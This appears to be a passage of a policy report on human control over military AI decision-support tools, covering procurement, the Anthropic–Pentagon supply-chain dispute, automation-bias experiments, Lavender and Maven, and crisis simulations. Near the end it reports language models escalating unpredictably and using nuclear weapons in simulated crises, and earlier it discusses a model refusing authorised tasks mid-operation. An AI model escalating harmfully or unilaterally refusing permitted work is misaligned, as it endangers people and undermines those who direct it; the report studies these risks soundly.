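Participants wanted the supplier's training data and test records for all three products. They also put more weight on legal review for decision support than for the other two. Some explained that such software could affect how commanders apply humanitarian law and directly affect civilians. This is some evidence that buyers do not regard a nomination tool as ordinary office software, even though the summit did not settle whether states must review it.

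Participants from different regions disagreed most over whom to trust after the sale. Those from West Asia and the Middle East strongly favoured taking over all maintenance and gave almost no votes to independent outside reviews. Several linked this to the large share of research done by government agencies in their region and to fears of foreign interference. Participants from Europe and North America were open to outside reviews and rarely insisted on taking over maintenance. Participants also disagreed by region about how much priority to give a supplier's duty to disclose newly found vulnerabilities in decision-support software.

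Outside review, control over retiring a system, and a "backdoor" through which the supplier could watch for faults all received few votes overall. Participants worried that an outside reviewer might leak secrets, and some suggested vetting the reviewer or giving the task to another government body or a parliamentary one. Many wanted to take over maintenance but admitted that their countries lacked the people to do it. A ministry without enough staff might do better to keep the supplier's engineers and insist on approving their updates.

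The votes show which safeguards the participants would put first, and Afina warns against treating the results as regional positions. None of the ten options concerned the user interface or a limit on use, so the exercise can't show how important buyers consider the one design problem that the Pathways to Action raises with industry.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A seller may also limit how its product is used. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude, a family of AI models made by the American company Anthropic, under a usage policy for government customers. In September the Pentagon insisted that it be able to use the models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. That account comes from the company's court petition, as reported by The Vanguard USA. Mondaq's *Federal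 Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* values the company's Pentagon contract at up to $200 million.

The talks failed. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Hegseth called the company a supply chain risk, a label that keeps defence contractors from using a firm's products in Pentagon work. Hegseth issued formal notices under two laws in March, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

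On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for public criticism, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. She wrote that the Defense Department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". In her view, officials could have stopped buying Claude, but could not use a security power to punish its maker as a warning to others.

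On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the company, upholding the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to prevent it from performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised under the contract. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They said they had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, which concerned a different law.

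The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority thought it sufficient that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. A right to approve updates would have met the concern about updates but not the one about training, because any company that trains a model influences how it behaves.

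On 13 October, Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, with all its judges if necessary. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands unless the full court takes the case or a higher court intervenes.

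### Who may limit military use?

The Pentagon holds that once it acquires a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose, and that private vendors should not dictate operations. One serious argument for this is democratic, since voters can remove a government and courts can try an officer, but neither can dismiss the head of a software company. A force also has to know that its tools will work. If a model refused a request during an operation because its maker disapproved, soldiers could die, and the commander would have had no say.

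TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that Anthropic says current models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions autonomously, and that it objects to AI-powered surveillance on ethical and civil grounds. The warning about reliability is technical information that the buyer can test, like an engine maker's maximum temperature. The objection to surveillance is a judgement about what a government should be allowed to do to its citizens, so testing could not settle it.

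Critics of the September ruling worry about its effect on other suppliers. The company argues that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, the technology industry's trade association, calls the ruling troubling and sees more uncertainty for contractors. Their concern is relevant to human control. Suppose the maker of the nomination tool designed it so that it could not recommend a strike based on a single phone record. The ICRC might welcome that design, but a defence ministry could regard it as a supplier blocking a function the ministry had paid for.

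Writing such limits into the contract before delivery best protects both sides. The buyer then knows what the software will not do and can choose another supplier if it objects. The seller can point to an agreed term instead of relying on its own policy. "Any lawful purpose" is a poor substitute, because a lawful use may be one nobody has tested the software for. It is also hard to reconcile with the tested use cases in paragraph 15, unless the ministry defines those cases itself. The United States has not accepted that paragraph, because it did not endorse the Pathways to Action, but the technical reason for the paragraph applies to American software too.

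Anthropic's two remaining limits, on autonomous weapons and on surveillance of Americans, would do little for the analyst with 72 seconds. The software that fills her list is not an autonomous weapon, because she formally approves each strike, and the surveillance limit does not apply because the trucks are foreign. The weapons limit might apply if her headquarters sent nominations to the drones without waiting for her answer.

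OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a contract with the department that limits its models to deployment in the cloud, meaning in data centres instead of on the weapon or vehicle itself. This makes some autonomous uses impractical, because a drone that has lost its radio link can't consult a model in a data centre, though a drone with a good connection could still receive instructions from one. If the company operates the service, it may also be able to keep its own safeguards running. But a cloud limit by itself restricts decision support very little, because a headquarters with a good connection can still produce 2,000 nominations a day.

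Company limits are also an unreliable basis for human control. Each company's limits apply only to that company, which can relax them under commercial pressure, and a ministry can buy from a competitor that has none. Governments that want an analyst to see independent evidence before every approval will have to require it of every supplier themselves.

### Does testing take too long?

GC REAIM warns that rapid innovation, driven by private investment and military demand, often undermines safe and responsible practice. A sales demonstration naturally shows the cases in which the software works. An official who fears falling behind an enemy may sign before asking when it fails, and a supplier that spends another month on tests may lose the contract to one that doesn't.

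Those who want faster purchasing reply that delay also kills people. Soldiers may die because they lack a working tool for finding missile launchers while a committee studies the tool's training data. Long procurement can also make testing less useful, because a model that passed tests on last year's vehicles may fail on this year's. At the European and North American consultation, some participants told UNIDIR that demand for rapid development was growing, partly because of the war in Ukraine. Participants elsewhere acknowledged that pressure but insisted that legal compliance was mandatory.

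The proposed test of 400 nominations would take up little of a two-month purchase. If an analyst needs half an hour to check each one against independent evidence, the test takes 200 hours, or one working week for five analysts. Obtaining the evidence could take far longer, particularly for towns the army has not yet entered. The ministry could therefore buy the tool for farmland first and agree in advance on the price and the pass mark for adding the towns. Soldiers would then get a useful tool quickly, without the ministry treating the untested part as finished.

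A rushed buyer also gives up bargaining power. After the government announced that it would move away from Claude, the Pentagon kept using it in its bombing campaign in Iran because it was "deeply embedded" in military systems, according to a Washington Post account quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. If the largest defence ministry struggles to remove a supplier's model, a smaller one should ask for test data, logs and control over updates before its units depend on the software. Once they do, a threat to cancel the contract would hardly be credible.

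## What part do civil society and researchers play?

A ministry that buys target-nomination software and the company that sells it both have reasons to keep quiet about its faults. Universities, human rights organisations and campaign groups have less reason to, but they know much less about the software. In the REAIM texts, governments welcome these groups' expertise but give them almost no formal power.

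### Their formal role at REAIM

Paragraph 5 of the Pathways to Action identifies REAIM's multistakeholder character as its "distinct added value", because technical, legal, ethical and other experts can help states produce and test practical ideas. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs accordingly invited academics and civil society to A Coruña and let them propose activities. The ministry's tentative programme had separate tracks for the high-level segment, the general public and experts. Outside groups are free to declare their support for the result, but the 45 endorsers listed in the ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) are all states.

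REAIM's text gives academia a task, which is to join states and industry in the basic research that paragraph 25 supports. It gives civil society no task of its own and mentions it only in paragraph 7's list of stakeholders and in the heading above the last four paragraphs. The endorsers could have invited civil society groups to monitor what governments do with the recommendations, but did not.

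### What they asked for in Geneva

The UN's first informal exchanges on military AI, held from 15 to 17 June 2026, were open to the "full participation" of academia and civil society, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. Academics and heads of non-governmental organisations were among the invited speakers. But the agenda, *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, 2026), included the question of how to allow outside input "while preserving State-led decision making". Klare (2026) reported in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the United States stayed away.

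Human Rights Watch focused on risks to civilians. In its briefing, it argues that a force cannot legally excuse a missing precaution by citing time pressure that it created through its own choice of method. This argument applies directly to a headquarters with 72 seconds per target. The organisation called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". Before lifting it, states would have to ensure, among other things, that a system's speed and scale stay within its users' cognitive capacities and that it uses no data gathered in breach of human rights.

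Human Rights Watch co-founded Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of several hundred organisations that first focused on autonomous weapons and later extended its mandate to decision-support systems. The Stop Killer Robots Youth Network (2026) told delegates that voluntary guidance alone would not protect people. It called for legal limits on the most dangerous uses of military AI, as well as a treaty on autonomous weapons. It also asked for testing and auditability, which the endorsers of the Pathways to Action already support.

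Marta Bo and Taylor Kate Woodcock of the Asser Institute think decision support raises its own questions and needs separate attention, including talks with developers and operators about concrete ways to preserve human judgement. One of their questions concerns war crimes trials, where prosecutors generally have to prove intent and knowledge. Suppose the truck by the warehouse was carrying bread and the strike killed its driver. The officer can say she believed the label "military supply vehicle", which would be an honest mistake of fact. An engineer may have known how often the label was wrong, but not that anyone would attack this truck. A prosecutor would need to show that one person had the knowledge that was split between the two.

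### Where did the phone record come from?

The software linked the truck to an armed group partly through a phone's location. Most of the debate about such a location record concerns its accuracy, but privacy organisations also ask whether the armed force was entitled to have it.

Privacy International's *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argued that developers now build military tools from all kinds of data, well beyond traditional intelligence. It gave the example of occupying powers that collect facial images from the people they control. It also cited Clearview AI, which built its facial recognition software from millions of images it had taken from the internet. Many national data protection authorities ruled that Clearview had broken the law, but the company reportedly still offers its technology to militaries.

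Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, lawyers and advocates from Privacy International and the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, discuss the meeting in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*. They write that most delegations affirmed that human rights law applies to military AI but then hardly discussed it, and that delegates largely treated datasets as neutral technical inputs. The three writers partly blame the setting, since a disarmament office convened the exchanges and most invited speakers specialised in humanitarian law.

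Human rights law and humanitarian law can lead to different conclusions about the same strike. Under human rights law, an interference with privacy needs a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and it must be necessary and proportionate. "Proportionate" here refers to the intrusion, whereas in humanitarian law it refers to the civilian harm expected from an attack. For example, striking a truck that carries shells may be lawful, but recording the movements of every handset in a town for a year to train software to recognise a supply driver's routine could still be unlawful.

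Human rights law also applies in peacetime, when developers gather training data and ministries sign contracts, long before there is an attack to assess under humanitarian law. In a second statement, Privacy International asked states for laws specifying which personal data armed forces may process, on what legal basis and under whose oversight. It also wanted AI companies to include minimum data-protection duties that cover civilians' data in their licences for military customers. A ministry could write the same duties into its contract for the nomination tool.

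Joris and colleagues set aside the wider dispute over how the two bodies of law fit together in wartime, which a defence ministry would probably raise first. An army resisting an invasion can hardly justify each intercepted signal to a judge beforehand. They also propose building on existing rules for civilian AI, including the EU's AI Act, but Privacy International itself points out that the Act's limits on biometric data do not apply to military purposes. Privacy International calls that exemption a gap, but it can also be seen as a choice that governments will defend. The human rights argument is more persuasive for data collected in peacetime or under a long occupation, when a force has time to seek authorisation and someone could check whether it had.

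### Does "responsible AI" legitimise military AI?

The Youth Network told delegates that the real question was whether military AI systems are acceptable. Critics of REAIM think its vocabulary leaves that question out. "Responsible" describes how someone uses a thing, so a discussion of responsible use tends to begin after the decision to use it. The Pathways to Action recognises in its first sentence that the responsible use of military AI "can and should contribute" to peace and security. A ministry could still reject a weapon after a legal review under paragraph 16, but the endorsers themselves do not rule out any type of system.

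Human Rights Watch adds that the language of "responsibility" is imprecise enough to obscure duties that states already have. Joris and colleagues similarly argue that "ethical" principles can inform the use of a technology but cannot substitute for law. A government that promises to be responsible may appear to be offering something new when it is only restating its legal duties in vaguer words.

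A coalition of organisations made the most far-reaching version of the argument during the Geneva meeting, in Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026). Its signatories included Access Now, European Digital Rights and Stop Killer Robots, according to CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military*. The signatories reject the idea that a "human in the loop" or guardrails inside a model can currently prevent the harm done by AI-accelerated targeting, and they think such proposals help normalise the technology. By this reasoning, giving the analyst with 72 seconds a better screen could do harm as well as good, because it would make a list of 2,000 nominations look properly supervised.

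The critics are right about the wording, but their claim that it encourages adoption is harder to support. The American strategy of January 2026 speeds up military AI without relying on REAIM's wording. The wording may have more effect in countries where parliament could still refuse to fund such systems, because a minister could cite an endorsement instead of answering the objection, but the signatories give no example of this.

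Their remedy is also broad. They want states to halt all use of AI tools in military targeting, which would seem to include a program that warns an officer about a hospital beside the target. Human Rights Watch's proposed moratorium would probably allow such a program, because a warning is not the basis for an attack. The narrower wording is easier to defend if, as the ICRC believes, some of these tools could help protect civilians.

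### The case for taking part

Those who work with REAIM can reply that a prohibition binds only the states that accept it. At the November 2026 conference on autonomous weapons, nearly 100 countries pushed to adopt binding rules quickly, and the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). The conference ended with what Stop Killer Robots called a "watered-down mandate" for two more years of talks, CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. If governments cannot agree to ban weapons that choose their own targets, they are unlikely to ban software that leaves the formal decision to a person, and officers are already working through the lists this software produces.

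Voluntary initiatives can also bring in companies. Michael Karimian of Microsoft was on the panel about industry behaviour in the A Coruña programme and was also an invited speaker in Geneva, although Joris and colleagues write that most of the big technology companies in this business took no active part there. Researchers can point to GC REAIM's phrase "responsible by design" in paragraph 9. However, neither the United States nor Russia is on Spain's list, so engagement through REAIM has not yet won over two of the governments that also resist prohibition.

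An organisation can combine the two approaches. Campaigners from Stop Killer Robots (2026) went to A Coruña and argued there that "unenforceable guidelines" were not enough. Argüello's *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction* combines an analysis of red lines with five questions to ask before signing a contract for military AI. But groups that attend risk having a host cite their presence as proof of consultation, even if nobody used their advice. Future hosts could publish the proposals they receive and explain why they rejected some, so that readers could judge what taking part had achieved.

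### What can outsiders check?

After a strike, investigators from a human rights organisation can interview witnesses, study satellite images and identify fragments of the munition. They may be able to prove that a truck was carrying bread, but they can't normally find out whether software nominated it as a target, what the officer reviewing it saw on screen or how long the officer looked. Human Rights Watch lists several causes of this opacity. Some are technical, as when nobody can trace a model's reasoning. Others are institutional, such as classification and trade secrets, and a government could choose to remove some of these.

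For now, outsiders depend on what insiders choose to reveal. The notes to the Human Rights Watch briefing cite a post on X by the US military's Central Command, trade-press reports and a blog post by Palantir, the company behind the Maven targeting software. Officials and suppliers tend to publicize speed and scale, so these sources contain little about errors. Leaks may be biased the other way, because people are more likely to leak what troubles them. The joint statement acknowledges that "much remains unclear" about what AI did in the strikes on Iran.

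Even excellent field research cannot show by itself whether the software makes more mistakes than people do, because the comparison requires knowing how many targets each selected. Suppose investigators document 30 attacks on civilian vehicles in a district where the army struck 3,000 vehicles, and learn from a leak that software nominated 20 of the 30 and analysts working without it chose the other 10. If the software supplied 1,000 of the 3,000 targets, its known error rate is 2 per cent, four times the analysts' 0.5 per cent. If it supplied 2,500, its rate is 0.8 per cent, less than half the analysts' 2 per cent. Investigators will also have missed some cases, and the analysts may have had harder targets.

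An armed force could settle much of this by publishing how many strikes it carried out each year, with separate totals for targets nominated by software and other targets, and the civilian harm it found in each group. A public register could list the tools that contribute to targeting, their suppliers and the kinds of personal data they use. When a strike kills civilians, the force could tell their families and independent investigators whether software played a part and what other evidence the officer had. Human Rights Watch wants states to provide accessible ways to seek redress, and families can hardly challenge a decision without knowing how the force reached it.

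The endorsers of the Pathways to Action did not commit to any of these disclosures. Paragraph 18 covers keeping audit trails but not publishing them, and the information-sharing in paragraph 23 concerns policies and methods. An enemy would learn little from annual totals published late. Vetted researchers could examine the more detailed records, much as some participants in UNIDIR's consultations suggested for outside reviewers.

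Just two percentages would help outsiders recognise rubber-stamping: the share of nominations that are wrong in realistic tests, and the share that reviewers reject. If a headquarters' daily list of 2,000 nominations contains about 100 errors and reviewers reject only two nominations, they approve about 98 wrong ones, even if both rejections are correct. Later checks may stop some of those before a strike, which would give the force a reason to publish the results of those checks too.

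## Does human control hold up in practice?

Armed forces rarely publish how often reviewers reject software recommendations, so much of the evidence comes from experiments. Participants know that nobody will die if they are wrong, but the researchers know the right answer, which investigators of a real strike often do not.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults to identify military aircraft, with 1,000 participants from each of nine countries (Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States). After five practice rounds, each participant labelled ten aircraft as friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, the participant then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly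 varied whether the recommendation was right and whether its source had completed extensive testing or was still undergoing it.

Participants who received advice changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least AI knowledge, familiarity and experience had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer. The chance rose to 25 per cent for people who knew somewhat more, then fell to 16 per cent for those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as beginners' overconfidence, in which a little knowledge makes people trust a system before they have learned where it fails.

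However, these figures include people who changed their answers after good advice as well as bad, so 25 per cent is not a rate of automation bias. The fall to 16 per cent could mean that knowledgeable people rejected more bad advice, or that they rejected more good advice.

Skill at the task also affected how people responded to AI advice. People who got every practice round wrong changed more than 25 per cent of their answers after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores. The perfect scorers were more willing to follow an AI that had completed its testing (about 20 per cent) than one that had not (16 per cent). People who could do the task themselves made better use of information about the software, which supports the period of familiarisation in paragraph 13 of the Pathways to Action.

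### Would soldiers do better?

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. On the easier aircraft, where participants could check the advice against what they saw, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Counting only trials in which the AI was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. The cadets' estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent, because they made only 20 such errors.

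The researchers also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent. They call this algorithm aversion, an unjustified distrust of a machine's output. The figure may be misleading. With 236 cadets, five easier trials each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, about 524 trials should have included AI advice. The researchers counted 516, so they seem to have included trials in which the cadet already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. If so, they counted many cases of agreement as aversion.

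Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped the cadets but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were better at the task from the start, with 77 per cent correct in practice against the civilians' 52 per cent, and they took the test three years later. They also paid more attention to whether a source had been tested, changing 8.5 per cent of their answers on advice from a well-tested source and 4.6 per cent on advice from one still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. That difference is encouraging for the Political Declaration's measure on training people to reduce automation bias, and for the testing requirements in paragraph 15 of the Pathways to Action. But the experiment could not measure omissions, such as failing to notice a hostile aircraft that the software had not flagged.

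*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports the experiment closest to real targeting. It tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a purpose-built replica of a military decision-support system, according to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduced in *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky (2026), a co-author, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The gap was widest when a strike would cause high collateral damage. He reports no evidence of automation bias but stresses that this is one study with clear limitations.

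This challenges the assumption that soldiers defer to machines, but a comparison with human analysts can't show how many errors reviewers catch. Suppose reviewers approve 90 of 100 nominations from analysts and 80 of 100 from software. They trust the software less, but if 30 of its nominations are wrong, they still approve at least 10 wrong ones.

Two other military studies add less. In a 2024 Australian experiment, reported in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), participants decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without AI labels on the screen. The labels had no significant effect in simple scenes, where people trusted their own eyes. The analyst with 72 seconds has no scene to look at, so we can learn little about her from this result. For *AI, trust, and the war room*,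 Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at two American war colleges and found that international oversight increased their trust in AI for strategic decisions. That should reassure governments that fear oversight would make their officers reluctant to use AI, though the survey measured officers' attitudes, not what they do with a recommendation.

An armed force can also create over-reliance even when its officers have no bias. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures might instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Horowitz and Kahn give an example from 2003, when established practice favoured the Patriot missile's automatic settings, and failures in its automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Distrust of a system can also lead to deaths. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the American warship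 USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. Both cases are as relevant to paragraph 19, which covers operational procedures, as they are to training.

### What helps a reviewer to disagree?

The summit texts suggest that explainability may help, and the Israeli experiment seems to support this. When participants received more detailed information, the gap between software and human analysts disappeared. But the gap closed because participants accepted the software more, which is an improvement only if its nominations are sound.

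Research outside the armed forces gives reason for caution. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises experiments in which explanations made people rely on AI too much. However, explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the output easier than doing the whole task alone. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people tend to believe long written explanations that sound plausible without examining their accuracy or logic. A link to the drone footage would let the analyst check the label on the truck by the warehouse, but a fluent paragraph about why the truck fits the pattern of a military supply vehicle might only make a wrong label more convincing.

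The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. An analyst who can approve a suggestion with one click but must write a justification for each rejection faces the same obstacle. The finding supports paragraph 27, on interface design, and makes it more regrettable that the paragraph sets no standard.

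A headquarters could also have the analyst classify the truck from the footage before the software's label appears. This would take time, but staff could do it for a random sample of nominations. *Trusting the Tool* reports that people over-rely less on AI if they have to decide before they see its recommendation. Participants in both aircraft experiments decided first, so the results may understate over-reliance in a headquarters where the label comes first. The experiments also put participants under time pressure and never made them wait, so the results don't show how long a compulsory pause should be.

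Better software may weaken human review. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 research review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently very accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. If the nomination tool is right 95 per cent of the time, reviewers will see long runs of good nominations and may stop looking for the bad ones. Testing under paragraph 15 can therefore reduce the tool's errors but make reviewers less likely to catch those that remain.

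### Israel's targeting systems in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war in Gaza. According to the report, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm the person was male, although the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

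The Israeli military rejected this account. In a statement to The Guardian the same month, it said it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Later articles have often omitted the dispute. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained*, for instance, presents the 10 per cent figure as fact.

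Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. Citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, they attribute the use of Lavender's output to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted under their rules of engagement. If so, any failure of control would lie with the commanders rather than the reviewers. If a commander lowers the score at which someone counts as a militant, reviewers can follow every procedure and still approve more civilians as targets. Such a failure would concern the summit principle in paragraph 19, on rules of engagement and accountability, more than the one in paragraph 12, on human judgement.

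A 10 per cent error rate across 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people were listed in error, but the reported rate may not have held for the whole list, and the army did not attack everyone on it. The reported review time of 20 seconds per name is more revealing, if it is accurate. Spending twelve minutes on each name would take 7,400 hours, which 20 reviewers working ten hours a day could finish in 37 days. An army at war could probably find 20 reviewers, so a staff shortage alone would not explain such short reviews.

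### Maven in the strikes on Iran

The United States began large-scale strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command, which ran the American operation, has confirmed that it used AI. Its spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, told Bloomberg that AI tools supported the initial screening of incoming data so that analysts could concentrate on higher-level analysis and verification, but he declined to name the tools (Manson, 2026, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*). By then US forces had struck more than 2,000 targets, 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours.

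Most of the rest comes from unnamed sources. People familiar with the operations told Manson that the tools included the Maven Smart System, a targeting and command platform made by Palantir, and that Anthropic's Claude was among the language models installed on it. Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian article that draws on The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, reports that Claude generated target recommendations, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets. Hawkins confirmed data screening but not target recommendation, and the two are very different tasks for a legal review. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven performed, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

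A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, close to the 72 seconds in the hypothetical headquarters. That average is not the review time per target, because planners may have prepared many of the targets months before and several teams could have reviewed them in parallel. Newsmax cites a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, which is a better guide to review during the war because staff presumably had fewer prepared targets left by then. Even that figure can't be converted to minutes per target without knowing the number of reviewers.

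The worst known harm to civilians was at a primary school in Minab, southern Iran, where a strike killed more than 165 people, most of them schoolgirls. According to Money.bg, a preliminary Pentagon investigation found that an American Tomahawk missile had probably hit the school. People familiar with the findings said the strike relied on outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Public satellite images show the building had been separate from the neighbouring military site since about 2017.

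If that is right, the mistake was in a record that people had failed to update, and it could have led to the same strike without any AI. Faster analytics may still have made a second check less likely. A reviewer who compared the nomination with the same database would have found a match, but a recent satellite image could have shown the school. The case therefore supports the ICRC's recommendations that an interface show how current its data are and that users consult other sources. The Pathways to Action has no equivalent of either. Paragraph 17 covers data integrity, but its examples are compromise, poisoning and manipulation, not outdated records.

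In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials say that the systems largely performed as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. This fits the experiments on effort and time, but the officials were judging as outsiders.

### Did the software cause the harm?

Neither war shows what effect the software had, because there is no similar campaign without it, with the same enemy, weapons and rules of engagement, for comparison. In Gaza, a permissive rule on civilian casualties could have led to many deaths with or without Lavender. Shereshevsky considers it an open question whether armies without such systems would have destroyed much less in a dense city, in a war between bitterly hostile parties.

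Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia. Civilian harm rose when the technology arrived, and Shabibi found no evidence that AI had reduced it. This is a fair challenge to claims that AI will protect civilians. However, the before-and-after comparison does not prove that AI caused the increase, because a force may change its rules, commanders or number of strikes at the same time as its software.

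Shereshevsky is more worried that AI will erode restraint without any breach of the law, even if every target it nominates is correct. The legal scholar Yuval Shany shares this fear. Humanitarian law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armed forces have often spared such targets because they lacked the time to find them all. In Shereshevsky's example, human analysts might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day, or about 180 times as many over a year.

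If this argument is right, paragraph 12 of the Pathways to Action has a weakness that better review cannot fix. An officer could carefully judge each of 50 strikes on a town and find each one proportionate, while nobody considers whether the town can survive all 50. One remedy the two scholars discuss would presume a strike unlawful if software had helped to select the target and the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold. Another would allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky concedes that "high-value" is hard to define and that a defender might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians. A headquarters could also avoid either rule by denying that software had selected the target. Shereshevsky adds that the argument rests on theory, not data.

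Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, made a related point about Iran to O'Connor, who reports that 13,000 targets had been struck after a month. Feldstein thinks leaders confused speed and scale with victory. Deciding whether another thousand strikes would bring the end of the war closer also takes human judgement, and people reviewing individual nominations are not in a position to make that decision.

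### Language models in simulated crises

Forecasts and advice to leaders raise a different danger, which researchers have studied by having language models play out international crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had eight simulated countries choose actions over 14 turns, with the same model running all eight in each simulation. They tested five models from the 2023 generation, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Llama 2. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

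In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues gave teams of national security experts, 214 people in all, a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation models simulate the same teams. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed significantly on individual actions, and could be more aggressive.

The concern persisted with newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Companies have since released more capable models, which may not behave the same way.

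In the simulations by Rivera and Payne, models replaced the leaders, which paragraph 12 of the Pathways to Action is meant to prevent. The results are a good reason to keep that rule, but they don't show what a general would do with a model's advice about the river crossing. She might reject an aggressive recommendation, as the Israeli participants were inclined to do when the stakes were high. A model that plays a president in a game may also behave differently from one that summarises intelligence for a staff. Payne's figure of 95 per cent applies to the scenarios and rules used in the simulation and is not an estimate of the chance of nuclear war. The most important experiment for decision support would give two groups of officers the same crisis, but only one group a model's advice, and compare how far each escalated.

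### Switching the software off

Under the Political Declaration, states should be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to respond, for example by disengaging or deactivating a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. Disengaging a system means taking it off the task, though it may keep running, as when an operator returns a Patriot battery to manual mode, while deactivating it means shutting it down. The Pathways to Action mentions decommissioning, which means retiring a system at the end of its life, but has no clause on stopping a deployed system in an emergency.

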